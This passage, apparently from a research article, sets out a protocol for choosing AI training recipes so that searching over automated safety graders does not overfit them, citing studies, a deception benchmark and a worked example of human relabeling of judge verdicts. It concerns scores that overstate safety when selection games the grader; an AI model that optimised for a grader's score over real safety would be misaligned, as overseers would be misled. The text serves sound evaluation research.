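3. Score all of these models once, on the same held-out prompts, and apply the rule.
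4. Report the winner's search score, its held-out score, the gap between them and the number of recipes trained. Use a common scale, such as headroom closed.
5. Have people label responses from the finalists, preferably on new prompts.
6. If the winner fails, reserve a new held-out grader before searching again.

Researchers have tested parts of this protocol, but not the whole. The best-tested part is scoring a finished candidate on items the search didn't use, which removed the average bias in Hu and Tang's searches over instructions. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark to choose among leading recipes, but they don't report Petri scores for the ones they rejected, so it is unclear whether this step improved the choice. Their audit of recipes at different leaderboard ranks supports including a mid-ranked recipe in the comparison. Without one, the deception winner's improvement over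 the untrained model would have seemed to come from the long search.

Lumer and colleagues repeated their search with three random seeds. All three searches produced real improvements, but the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. They therefore treat the gap as a warning sign, not a calibrated measure of overfitting. A developer shouldn't correct one search's score by subtracting the gap found in another.

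Human labeling of finalists is the least tested step. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report human ratings of the winning models' responses. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before including it. This check can reveal a broken benchmark, but a grader that scores those responses correctly may still misjudge the output of a recipe selected for high scores. Lumer and colleagues had one author label 48 pairs of claims and citations, which is enough to detect a badly flawed judge but too few to compare two close finalists.

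The choice of responses to label also matters. Starting with prompts on which the judge gives two finalists different verdicts is efficient, but labeling only those can be misleading. Suppose the judge compares recipes A and B on 400 new prompts and marks only A's response as safe on 40 and only B's on 20, so A leads by 20 prompts, or 5 points. People then label the 60 pairs of responses and find that only A's is safe on 28 and only B's on 20, which reduces A's lead on these prompts to 8.

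The judge may also have missed differences on the other 340 prompts, where it gave both recipes the same verdict. People label the response pairs for a random 40 of these prompts and find two on which only B is safe and none on which only A is. Scaled up to all 340, that gives B a lead of 17 prompts. Overall, B is ahead by 9 prompts, or about 2 points, with a standard error of about 3. The developer has paid for 200 labels and still can't say which recipe is safer, but now knows that the judge's 5-point lead for A was unreliable. Any further labels should go to the same 340 prompts, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from them.
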